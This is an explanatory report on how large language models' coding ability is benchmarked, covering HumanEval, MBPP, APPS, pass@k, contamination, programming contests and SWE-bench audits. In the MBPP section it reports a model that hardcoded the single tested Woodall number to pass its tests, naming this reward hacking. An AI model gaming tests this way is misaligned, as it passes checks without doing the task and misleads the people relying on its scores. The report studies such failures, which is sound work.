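# How Well Large Language Models Write Code: Benchmarks, Failure Modes and What They Imply for Capability Forecasts

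## How a model's code is tested

Program synthesis is the task of producing a program that meets a given description. Researchers have worked on it since the 1940s and 50s, for most of that time using systems that reasoned in logic or searched through candidate programs. Since 2021 they have shifted their attention to large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Some of that text is code, so a model can also continue a program, and a person can ask for a program in ordinary language.

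Early models completed single lines and short functions, while current ones work on whole software projects. Researchers mostly judge both in the same way, by setting a task, running the model's code and checking what it does. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. Earlier research in the field had already encountered most of the difficulties that make benchmark scores hard to interpret.

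### Program synthesis before language models

One early approach treated programming as theorem proving. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, start from a logical specification, which states what conditions the output must meet but not how to compute it. For the whole-number square root of n, the specification is to find an integer z such that z² ≤ n < (z+1)². For sorting a list, the output must be in order and must be a rearrangement of the input. The system then tries to prove that such an output exists for every legal input. The proof has to show how to find the output, and the method records the piece of program built so far beside each step. When the goal reduces to "true", the piece recorded beside it is the finished program, and the proof guarantees that it meets the specification. The method had no working implementation in 1978.

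Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) describe two obstacles to this approach in their survey, *Program Synthesis*. A complete logical specification was often as hard to write as the program itself, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. A leading system of the time could explore a space of 10^79 programs, but finding an expert's version of MD5, a standard routine for computing a short fingerprint of a file, would have meant exploring a space of 10^5943.

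Examples are easier to write than logic. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied Excel help forums and found that people who wanted a small text-processing program usually described it with sample inputs and the outputs they wanted. Gulwani's system wrote programs from such examples. Given "International Business Machines" as input and "IBM" as output, it could find a program that loops over the text and joins the capital letters. The search took a fraction of a second because it covered only a small, purpose-built language, with commands for cutting out pieces of text, joining them, looping and choosing between cases. Microsoft later shipped the method in Excel as FlashFill.

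The weakness of examples is that many programs fit them. According to Gulwani and colleagues, FlashFill's small language may contain millions of programs that turn "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", and most of them will give the wrong result for some other name. Only more examples from the user can rule out the wrong programs.

Language models removed the need for both the logic and the special-purpose language. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked models to write programs in Python, a general-purpose language that professionals use, from a sentence or so of English and a few examples. The models had learned Python's grammar from their training text, so nobody had to build it in. *LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis* (2025) reports that language models with extra training on programming from examples, the older method's task, now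 match or beat most symbolic systems at it if they can generate enough candidate programs.

A language model produces a likely continuation of the text, so there is no longer a guarantee that the output is a working program, and someone has to check it afterwards. People now do much of this checking with input-output examples, but a wrong program can still fit all of them.

### One problem, from prompt to score

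Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. HumanEval and MBPP, by Austin and colleagues, were among the first benchmarks of this kind for language models. One HumanEval problem is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd elements in even positions. The prompt, meaning the text the model receives, contains the function's first line and a short description with three examples: [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] should give 9, and [30, 13, 24, 321] should give 0. Python list positions start at zero, so 5 and 7 are in even positions in the first list.

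The model continues the prompt one token (a word, part of a word or symbol) at a time. It picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different programs, each called a sample. The evaluators cut each sample off where the model begins something new, such as a second function, and run what remains on inputs with known answers. These checks are called unit tests. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 per problem, and a sample counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Chen and colleagues ran the samples in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer and the network, because code that nobody has read can do damage.

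Suppose a sample leaves out the "odd" condition and adds up every number in an even position. If the three examples are the tests, it correctly returns 12 for the first list and 9 for the second, but it returns 54 for the third, where the answer should be 0, so it fails. It would have passed with only the first two tests.

Before 2021 most researchers scored generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words that two texts share. The faulty sample could get a high BLEU score because it might match the reference word for word except for one missing condition. A correct program that picks out every second element in some other way, with other variable names, might share little text with the reference and get a low score. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) had already pointed out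 in *SPoC* that "if (b)" and "if (b == true)" do the same thing when b is a true-or-false value, though the texts differ. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU for their model's samples, the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily. Running the code avoids this problem and is also how programmers check each other's work.

Tests can miss errors. One MBPP problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. In its three tests, the character occurs at most twice, as the letter l does in "hello". Every program that Austin and colleagues got from their best model deleted all occurrences instead, so it passed the tests but was wrong. A string with more occurrences, such as "hellolloll", exposes the mistake.

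In a second, odder case, the task was to recognise Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. The prompt showed the model all three tests, and only one used a real Woodall number, 383. The model wrote a program that answers "true" for 383 and "false" for everything else. This is an early instance of reward hacking, which means getting a passing score without doing the intended task.

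Hidden tests, which the model does not see while it works, make that trick much harder. Kulal and colleagues split their tests into public and hidden sets in 2019. Their system could try candidate programs on the public tests, but it had to submit one final program, which was then run on the hidden tests too. Hiding the tests does not fix the string problem, where the tests were too weak whether or not the model could see them. No set of tests covers everything that matters in code, either. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes among the method's limits that it depends on good tests and works only on code that can run, and points to human review for the aspects of quality that automatic scores miss.

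### Counting several attempts: pass@k

Because sampling is random, a score based on one attempt per problem is noisy. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions to a problem passes its tests. The direct way to estimate it is to draw k samples per problem and check whether any passes, but this gives only a yes or no for each problem, so the total can vary considerably between runs.

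Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples, count the number c that pass, and work out how often a random choice of k from the n would include at least one success. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n−c, k) of those choices contain only failures. So for one problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. If fewer than k samples failed, every choice includes a success and the value is 1.

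Say a model produces n = 10 samples and c = 2 of them pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 8/10 = 0.20, which is the share of samples that pass. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples from the ten, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

The formula with C(n, k) is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions its estimates average out at the true value. A simpler method treats 0.20 as the chance of success on each try and computes 1 − (1 − 0.20)^5, which gives 0.67. Its estimates are too low on average because it effectively puts each sample back before drawing the next, so the same failure can be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 for values of k up to 100.

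The same model can thus score 0.20 or 0.78 depending on k, and the relevant score depends on who chooses among the samples. For k above 1, pass@k assumes someone who can tell which of the k samples is right, as the tests can. Pass@1 is closer to the experience of a programmer who accepts a single suggestion from an autocomplete tool without that help. The two scores may also come from different settings. Chen and colleagues found that more varied samples help when k is large and hurt when k is 1, so they tuned the randomness of the sampling separately for each k.

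### From single functions to software projects

Most professional programming changes code that already exists. A repository contains a software project's files and the history of their changes. Users and developers report faults or request features in written notes called issues. Someone who has a fix then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the repository. According to *About pull requests*, from the hosting site GitHub, other people can discuss the change line by line and automated checks can run on it before anyone merges it. Benchmarks can use an old issue as the task and the project's own tests to check the model's solution.

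A model that only continues text is poorly suited to such work, which requires finding the right files first. A coding agent is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, checking the result of each step before taking the next. The scaffold is the software that gives the model these tools and manages its steps. A score on an agent benchmark therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a better scaffold can raise the score without any change to the model. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of 48 studies, credits part of the early gains on repository tasks to better interfaces between agent and computer. The review also found that people remained involved, but their work shifted from writing code to dividing up tasks and reviewing the results.

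Even a sound test can become uninformative through contamination or saturation. A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or answers appear in a model's training data, which lets the model recall a solution instead of working it out. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to avoid this, because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. Writing new problems helps only until copies of them spread across the web. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, though it can still identify weak models.

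### Why forecasters watch code

Code is unusually easy to check, which helps in training models as well as measuring them. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Tests provide an inexpensive training signal without a human judge. If Wei is right, coding ability should rise early and fast, and faster than ability at work that cannot be checked automatically. Coding scores may therefore overstate general progress.

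Money is another reason. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* (November 2026) reports that coding agents became the biggest source of business for the companies that make the models, and the heaviest users are nearly always software engineers. A gain in coding ability soon increases revenue, which pays for the next round of models.

The most important reason for forecasts is that AI research is partly programming. Researchers write code to train models, run experiments and prepare data. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock market listing, said its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The filing also described a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. If such a loop is strong,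 progress in AI could speed up.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) names measures of AI's contribution to AI research as the most direct evidence, but adds that the laboratories own the most informative data. Outsiders see little of that data, so they use public coding results as a substitute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts software engineering benchmarks among the tests relevant to AI research, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that companies also report what fraction of engineering tasks a model can solve in their own codebase.

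Coding benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) singles out two bottlenecks in that research: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. A benchmark task, by contrast, has a set goal and a test that gives a quick result. More automation also need not speed up progress, since it may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

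### The kinds of evidence

No single type of study settles how well models write code. The main types, with the question that each can answer, are these:

- Short problems with hidden tests: can a model turn a clear description into a correct function or contest solution?
- Repairs to real codebases: can it find and fix a fault in software that other people wrote?
- Long building projects: can it produce a whole program, and go on extending it without breaking what already works?
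- Tasks timed against human experts: how long a job can it finish? The answer takes the form of a time horizon, the length of task, in expert working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.
- Error analyses: when the code is wrong, what kind of mistake is it?
- Studies of reward hacking: how often does a passing score come without the intended work?
- Scaling experiments: how does the score change with the size of the model, its training and the number of attempts?
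- Randomised trials with developers: do working programmers get more done with these tools than without them?
- Records of real use: what do people build with the models outside experiments, and does the code last?

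## Short problems with hidden tests: single functions and programming contests

The standard benchmarks for short programs date from 2021, when the best models failed most problems in each of them on the first try. In 2026 AI systems outscored every human at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for school pupils, and at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a yearly contest in Japan for some of the world's best competitive programmers. Most of that improvement is real, but some scores along the way were too high because the tests were weak or because the problems were probably in the models' training data.

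### The benchmarks of 2021

Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) contains 974 problems. Austin and colleagues asked crowdworkers who knew basic Python to write a problem statement, usually one sentence long, a function that solves it and three tests. The median solution has five lines. In a random sample of 100 problems, 58 were mathematical, such as computing the volume of a sphere, and 43 involved processing lists (a problem could count as both).

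The largest model, with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), solved 59.6% of the test problems. This often-quoted figure is a pass@80 score, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 80 samples is correct. Only about 15 to 17% of individual samples were correct, and many solved problems had just one or two correct samples. The single-sample rate was still notable for a model whose training text contained web pages about programming but no dedicated collection of source code.

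The model solved only three fewer problems when the prompt included one test instead of three, so it was mostly working from the description. Copying from the training data also explains little of its performance, since only 32 of the 974 problems had more than half the lines of their reference solution appear in a single training document.

Many of the failures on the original set were partly due to how the problems were written. Some statements were very vague, such as a request to "count the number of squares in a rectangle". Austin and colleagues edited part of the set by hand to remove ambiguities and awkward function formats, then compared results on both versions of 100 problems. The largest model solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the edited versions.

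HumanEval is smaller, with 164 problems. Chen and colleagues used it to test Codex, a 12-billion-parameter OpenAI model with extra training on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, while GPT-3, a general language model without that training, solved none. With 100 samples per problem, Codex solved 70.2%.

Success rates varied widely around the average. A single Codex sample had a 90% chance of correctly adding one to every number in a list. The chance was 17% for summing the odd elements in even positions and 0.5% for a pair of functions that scramble and unscramble a string by rotating groups of three characters.

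In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, most of the benefit of drawing 100 samples depended on having tests to choose among them. A version of Codex with further training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose among 100. When they instead chose the sample to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

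APPS was much harder. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from sites where programmers practise and compete, and sorted them into introductory, interview and competition levels. The descriptions average 293 words, and most problems in the test half require a whole program that reads input and prints an answer. The best model in the original study, GPT-Neo, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems, 0.57% of the interview problems and none of the 1,000 competition problems. GPT-3 solved 3 of the 5,000 test problems. About 59% of its programs for the introductory problems contained syntax errors, so Python could not run them.

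Hendrycks and colleagues also reported a more lenient score, the average share of tests that a program passes. GPT-Neo scored about 15% on introductory problems by that measure. The stricter score is the better guide because a program that passes 15% of its tests is wrong.

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Model | One sample | Any of many samples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3 | 137-billion-parameter model | 15–17% | 59.6% (80 samples) | Austin and colleagues |
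| HumanEval | 7.7 on average | Codex | 28.8% | 70.2% (100 samples) | Chen and colleagues |
| APPS, introductory | 21.2 on average across the test set | Codex | 4.1% | 25.0% (1,000 samples) | Chen and colleagues |
| APPS, competition | as above | Codex | 0.02% | 3.2% (1,000 samples) | Chen and colleagues |

Contest problem statements usually include a few worked examples, which anyone can use to check a program before submitting it. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 Codex samples per APPS problem, discarded those that failed the three examples in the statement, and submitted one of the rest. This raised the success rate on introductory problems from 4.1% to 22.8% without changing the model.

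### How many of the passes were wrong

Austin and colleagues wrote deliberately awkward tests for 50 MBPP problems to estimate how many wrong programs had passed the normal tests. The largest model solved 33 of the problems by the normal tests and 29 when the awkward tests were added, so roughly 12% of its apparent successes were false.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, did the same for all of HumanEval with a tool named EvalPlus. They showed ChatGPT each reference solution with some existing test inputs and asked for more, which gave about 30 starting inputs per problem. A program then made random changes that kept each input's type, such as adding one to a number or dropping an item from a list, until it had roughly 1,000 more inputs per problem. The tool ran the reference solution on every input and compared its output with that of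 the model's program, so nobody had to work out the right answers by hand. For 83 problems, the team also wrote conditions that a legal input must meet, so that a model would not be penalised for failing on inputs outside the problem's intended scope.

The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6, by one count, to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its passing programs was wrong. One HumanEval problem is to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted them and then turned the result into a set, a Python structure that does not keep order. The order happened to come out right on the short lists in the original tests.

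The models' ranking also changed. ChatGPT scored higher than Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, on the old tests (73.2% to 71.3%) but lower on the new ones (63.4% to 67.1%). A gap of two or three points on the original HumanEval is therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

Liu and colleagues also found errors in the reference solutions to 18 problems, or 11% of the total. One solution, a function for checking dates, lacked a pair of brackets and so rejected the 31st of every month. None of the original tests included such a date.

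Liu and colleagues also made a reduced set of about 16 tests per problem, keeping mainly those that had exposed wrong programs from other models. This set caught wrong programs nearly as well as the full set of 764 tests per problem, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it.

The problem was worse on APPS, and the original paper made it look small. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the 12 GPT-Neo programs that had passed problems with only two tests, and 8 of them (two thirds) were wrong. They divided the 8 by all of the nearly 900 problems with two tests and reported a false positive rate below 1%. That rate is correct as a share of all those problems, but it is low mainly because GPT-Neo failed almost all of them.

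Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, took 50 problems from APPS and 50 from HumanEval that one of their models had apparently solved, and read one passing program for each. They found that 60% of the APPS programs and 30% of the HumanEval programs were wrong. These rates are higher than those from EvalPlus partly because Li and colleagues drew many programs per problem (10,000 for APPS and 200 for HumanEval), and each extra sample is another chance for a wrong program to pass the tests.

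Three or eight tests per problem were enough to show that models were improving quickly. HumanEval scores rose from 28.8% to 76.2% within two years, even though only the later model was scored on the stricter set, and that rise is far too large for weak tests to explain. But so few tests were not enough to support an exact success rate, especially one based on the best of many samples.

### AlphaCode and mass sampling

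Programming contests have better tests than most benchmarks, because the organisers expect thousands of people to look for shortcuts. In a typical Codeforces contest, participants get 5 to 10 problems and about three hours. They submit programs to a server, which runs them on hidden tests with limits on time and memory. Each wrong submission is penalised in points or time.

In one problem of medium difficulty, the program must decide whether typing a string s can produce a string t if the typist may press Backspace in place of any letter. Backspace deletes the letter before it. Trying every combination would take too long, since a string may have 100,000 letters and the program has two seconds. The solution is to work backwards from the ends of both strings. If the last letters match, the program moves on to the next pair. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace there, so the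 program removes two letters from the end of s and compares again. The code for this method is short, but the problem statement contains no hint of it.

AlphaCode, a system from Google DeepMind, solved that problem and many like it in 2022. Li and colleagues first trained a model on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub and then on some 13,000 contest problems with human solutions. For each new problem the system then worked in three steps:

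1. It generated a very large number of programs, up to millions, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, it put random topic labels and difficulty ratings into the prompt.
2. It ran them on the examples in the problem statement and discarded every program that failed, which removed about 99%.
3. It grouped the survivors by behaviour. A second model invented further inputs, and programs that gave the same outputs on them went into the same group. The system submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

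The last step doesn't require correct answers for the invented inputs. Li and colleagues suggest that it works because correct programs produce the same outputs while incorrect ones fail in many different ways, so a large group of programs with matching outputs is more likely to be correct.

With ten submissions per problem, the best version solved 34.2% of the problems in a test set that appeared online after all of the model's training data. Li and colleagues had generated extra tests for this set, which cut the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. But in 46% of the cases they examined, the accepted program was either wrong or too slow for a real contest.

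Codeforces' own judging avoids that problem. In simulated entries to ten contests with more than 5,000 participants each, AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. Its estimated place ranged from the top 21% to the top 74%. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022), only DeepMind had supplied such results at the time.

AlphaCode's place in the middle of the field therefore depended on both the model and an enormous search through candidate programs, whereas a human contestant writes only a few programs per problem. The search was possible only because every problem came with examples that a computer could check programs against.

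### Problems newer than the model

By 2024 HumanEval, MBPP and APPS had been on the web for three years, along with many solutions. Developers can remove exact copies from their training data, but their filters easily miss rephrased problems. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this contamination by recording each problem's publication date. Jain, Han and colleagues collected 511 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests between May 2023 and May 2024. To test a model fairly, they counted only problems published after its training data ended.

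Comparing scores by publication date suggests that some models had memorised older problems. One DeepSeek model's score dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, and GPT-4o's dropped on those published from November 2023 onwards, just after its stated training cutoff. If the later problems had simply been harder, all models' scores should have dropped from the same date.

Jain and colleagues also compared the scores of many models on LiveCodeBench and HumanEval. Some did well on both, but others, mostly fine-tuned open models, did well on HumanEval and poorly on LiveCodeBench's newer problems. Their training had probably fitted them to HumanEval-like exercises, even if the data didn't include the exact problems.

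LiveCodeBench deliberately left out the hardest contest problems because nearly all models would have scored zero. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes them. It collects 584 problems from Codeforces, the IOI and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main contest for university teams, each captured before solutions or discussions appeared online. Difficulty follows the Codeforces rating system, which is similar to chess ratings. A contestant rated 2000 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2000. Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those up to 3000 as medium and the rest as hard.

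In June 2025 all 20 models in the main table scored 0% on the hard problems with one try and no outside tools, but more than 99.9% of human participants fail to solve those problems too. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 53.5% of the medium problems and 83.1% of the easy ones. Its overall rating of 2116 put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants.

The results lower down the table show that a high score on one coding benchmark does not guarantee a high score on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but solved 14.1% of the easy problems in this benchmark and none of the others.

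Zheng and colleagues, a team that included olympiad medallists, also labelled the problems by the kind of thinking they require. Models did best on problems that can be solved with a known technique or a long but systematic derivation, and worst on those with short solutions that depend on one unexpected observation. The team concluded that the models' high contest ratings came largely from precise coding and tool use, and much less from superior reasoning.

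### The contests of 2025 and 2026

*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) soon challenged that conclusion. It compared models with the medal thresholds of past contests and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached silver level for one year of the IOI and bronze for five others. Models may have trained on problems from old contests, so results from new ones are better evidence.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) recounts the main contest results. An OpenAI system narrowly missed a bronze medal at the IOI in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI's system scored at gold level there, behind only five of the 330 human participants. At the ICPC World Finals that year, a group of OpenAI's general reasoning models solved all twelve problems, which would have won the contest, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold level. OpenAI said it had not trained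 its systems specially for these events.

AtCoder's finals have an algorithm division, in which programs must give exact answers, and a heuristic division. Contestants in the heuristic division get an optimisation problem, such as planning a factory's output, for which nobody expects a perfect solution, and the best score wins. An OpenAI model came second in the 2025 heuristic final, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho.

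An AI system first won a smaller heuristic contest on the same site in December 2025. According to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 people in four hours. It ran on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which cost about $1,300 to use. One win can give a misleading picture of the agent's ability, since it had placed between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests and its overall rating corresponded to 66th place among active users.

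The 2026 AtCoder finals were less close. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, entered a system in an exhibition match against the finalists. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour humans, but that the system still won by a wide margin. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

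In the algorithm division the next day, the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the twelve human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points, and the best human scored 4,300. It had no internet access. The Decoder describes it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of added software that lets it use more computing power on each problem. Two of the problems took it hours, one of them about three. Borys Minaiev, who works on such models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the team could not have solved most of the set.

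This result bears directly on Zheng and colleagues' conclusion a year earlier that models won contests mainly through precise coding. Psyho describes AtCoder's algorithm problems as heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement, so if that conclusion were right, models should have struggled with them.

An AI system also outscored every human contestant at the 2026 IOI. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600 on the same problems as the contestants, during the contest and under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions. The threshold for a gold medal was 361.12. The top score among the nearly 400 contestants was 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

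Unlike OpenAI, Ginsburg's team trained specifically for contests. They tested a fairly small model on the previous year's problems, the IOI 2025 set, where it initially scored 130. Training on a collection of 22,000 problems raised its score to 291. It reached 468, above that year's gold threshold of 438.3, once it could generate many different solutions, evaluate them and refine them using the feedback. This search added 177 points, about as much as the 161 from training. AlphaCode had also produced many candidates and checked them, but it could only choose among finished programs, while the newer system can also repair them.

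### Which of these tests are saturated

HumanEval is saturated. Zheng and colleagues described scores on it as near perfect in mid-2025, when the top models were far weaker than those of late 2026. A tenth of the original reference solutions contain errors and some descriptions are vague, so the last few points may measure the benchmark's faults. MBPP is no harder, and Jain and colleagues judged in 2024 that neither benchmark was still sufficient for assessing new models. Researchers still use the versions with more tests. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026), for example, includes both HumanEval-Plus and MBPP-Plus. These versions are useful for checking whether a new technique helps or harms a model, but they are of almost no use for determining which leading model codes best.

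APPS stayed useful for longer. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) collects results in which GPT-4, using the CodeChain prompting method, scored 71.1% on introductory problems, 55.0% at interview level and 23.3% at competition level. Those scores left room for improvement, but a high score today would be hard to interpret because the problems are old and public and the tests accept many wrong programs.

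Fresh problems prevent contamination, but models can still saturate a benchmark that uses them. The 2024 version of LiveCodeBench took its AtCoder problems from beginners' rounds and its Codeforces problems from the two lowest divisions. New problems of that kind can hardly separate systems that beat world finalists. LiveCodeBench Pro has far more headroom, but its scores of zero on hard problems come from mid-2025 models and don't show what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

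The contests are also nearing the limit of what they can measure. Once a system solves twelve problems out of twelve, or five out of five, a better system can only match it or finish sooner. The IOI result was about 65 points short of the maximum. Heuristic contests should remain useful the longest because their scores have no fixed maximum.

### What a short problem leaves out

Contest results from 2026 are strong evidence that the best systems can find an efficient algorithm for a new, completely described problem and implement it correctly. They now do this better than the best people. Memorised solutions cannot explain the results, because the problems were new. Weak tests cannot explain them either, because the human contestants faced the same judging.

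The comparison with people is fair in time but not in other resources, because a system can work on many candidate programs at once during the few hours that a contestant works alone. This makes no difference to someone who only wants the answer, as long as the price is acceptable, and Sakana AI's bill suggests that it can be. But it matters for inferring how capable a model is when it gets one attempt.

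Large-scale search also needs a way to check candidate programs. Contest problems include worked examples, and the server reports whether a submission passed. When Chen and colleagues removed the tests, most of the gain from 100 samples disappeared. Current models rely less on blind sampling than Codex did, but feedback still gained a small model 177 points in 2026, according to Ginsburg's figures. Much ordinary programming has no such feedback until somebody writes the tests.

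A short problem also has no existing code to read and no colleagues whose work might break, and nobody will need to change the program later. Understanding AI therefore declined to call human programmers obsolete after the AtCoder result, "at least not yet".

The largest omission from these benchmarks is the work of deciding what the program should do. A contest problem specifies the input format, maximum input size, time limit and exact output, and testers have usually checked the wording for gaps before the contest. On MBPP, clearer wording and better-formed tests raised the same model's score from 63% to 79%, which gives a rough idea of how much this preparation helps. That model was weak by current standards. Stronger models may be better at inferring what an unclear request means, but a benchmark with only clear requests cannot measure this.

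## Repairing real codebases: SWE-bench and the audits of it

SWE-bench tests whether models can repair faults in a large existing codebase, which short problems don't test. The best scores rose from 2% in 2023 to 96% in 2026. During 2026, auditors found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct fixes, others accept wrong ones, and models can recite some of the answers from memory.

### How a merged pull request becomes a task

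Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the changed tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it.

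One of them concerns Django usernames, and its parts are typical:

1. **The issue text.** Django accepts a username that ends in a line break, and it shouldn't. The average issue is 195 words long.
2. **The repository just before the fix.** On average this is about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests.
3. **Tests that must change from fail to pass.** For this issue, such a test would submit a name with a line break at the end and expect Django to reject it.
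4. **Tests that must keep passing.** These regression tests check, for instance, that Django still accepts ordinary names. The median task has 51 of them.

The model gets the first two parts and never sees the tests. It submits a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add, and it solves the task only if every test passes. The original programmer's fix is called the gold patch. For the username issue, it replaces one symbol in each of two search patterns. The average gold patch changes 33 lines in one or two files, so much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change.

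Programmers wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix they already had. They had no reason to write tests that would accept every other correct fix or reject every wrong one. Most of the faults that auditors later found result from this.

### From 2% to 96%

Claude 2, the best model in the original study, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It could not explore the repository, so a search program picked files that shared words with the issue and put them in the prompt. At one common limit on prompt length, the search program missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Even when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the gold patch changes, it solved only 4.8%.

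Some of the failures came from flaws in the benchmark. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that became the standard version. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each, and removed those with vague issues or unfair tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that the best models of early 2025 scored 40 to 52% on this set.

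By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In June, R&D World (2026) collected scores from developers' own documents, including 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In November, *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) listed 96.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, but gave no source for either.

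| Date | Model | Task set | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | SWE-bench, 2,294 tasks | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | Best models | Verified, 500 tasks | 40–52% | METR |
| February 2026 | Best model | Verified | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | 88.6% | R&D World |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Verified | 95.5% | R&D World |
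| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Verified | 96.0% | *From Repositories to Training Environments* |
| November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Verified | 96.2% | *From Repositories to Training Environments* |

The models ran in different scaffolds, so small differences between rows mean little. The benchmark is also saturated. November's two leading models are 0.2 points apart on Verified, but in the same paper they are almost 15 points apart on the harder SWE-bench Pro (79.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol).

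### OpenAI's audit of the hardest tasks

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether this was due to limits of the models or flaws in the tasks. It examined the 138 tasks that o3, an older model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests require details of the solution that the issue leaves open. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that gives its function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the issue doesn't mention. For example, a pull request to the mathematics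 library SymPy fixed three separate problems, but the task describes only one of them and tests all three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

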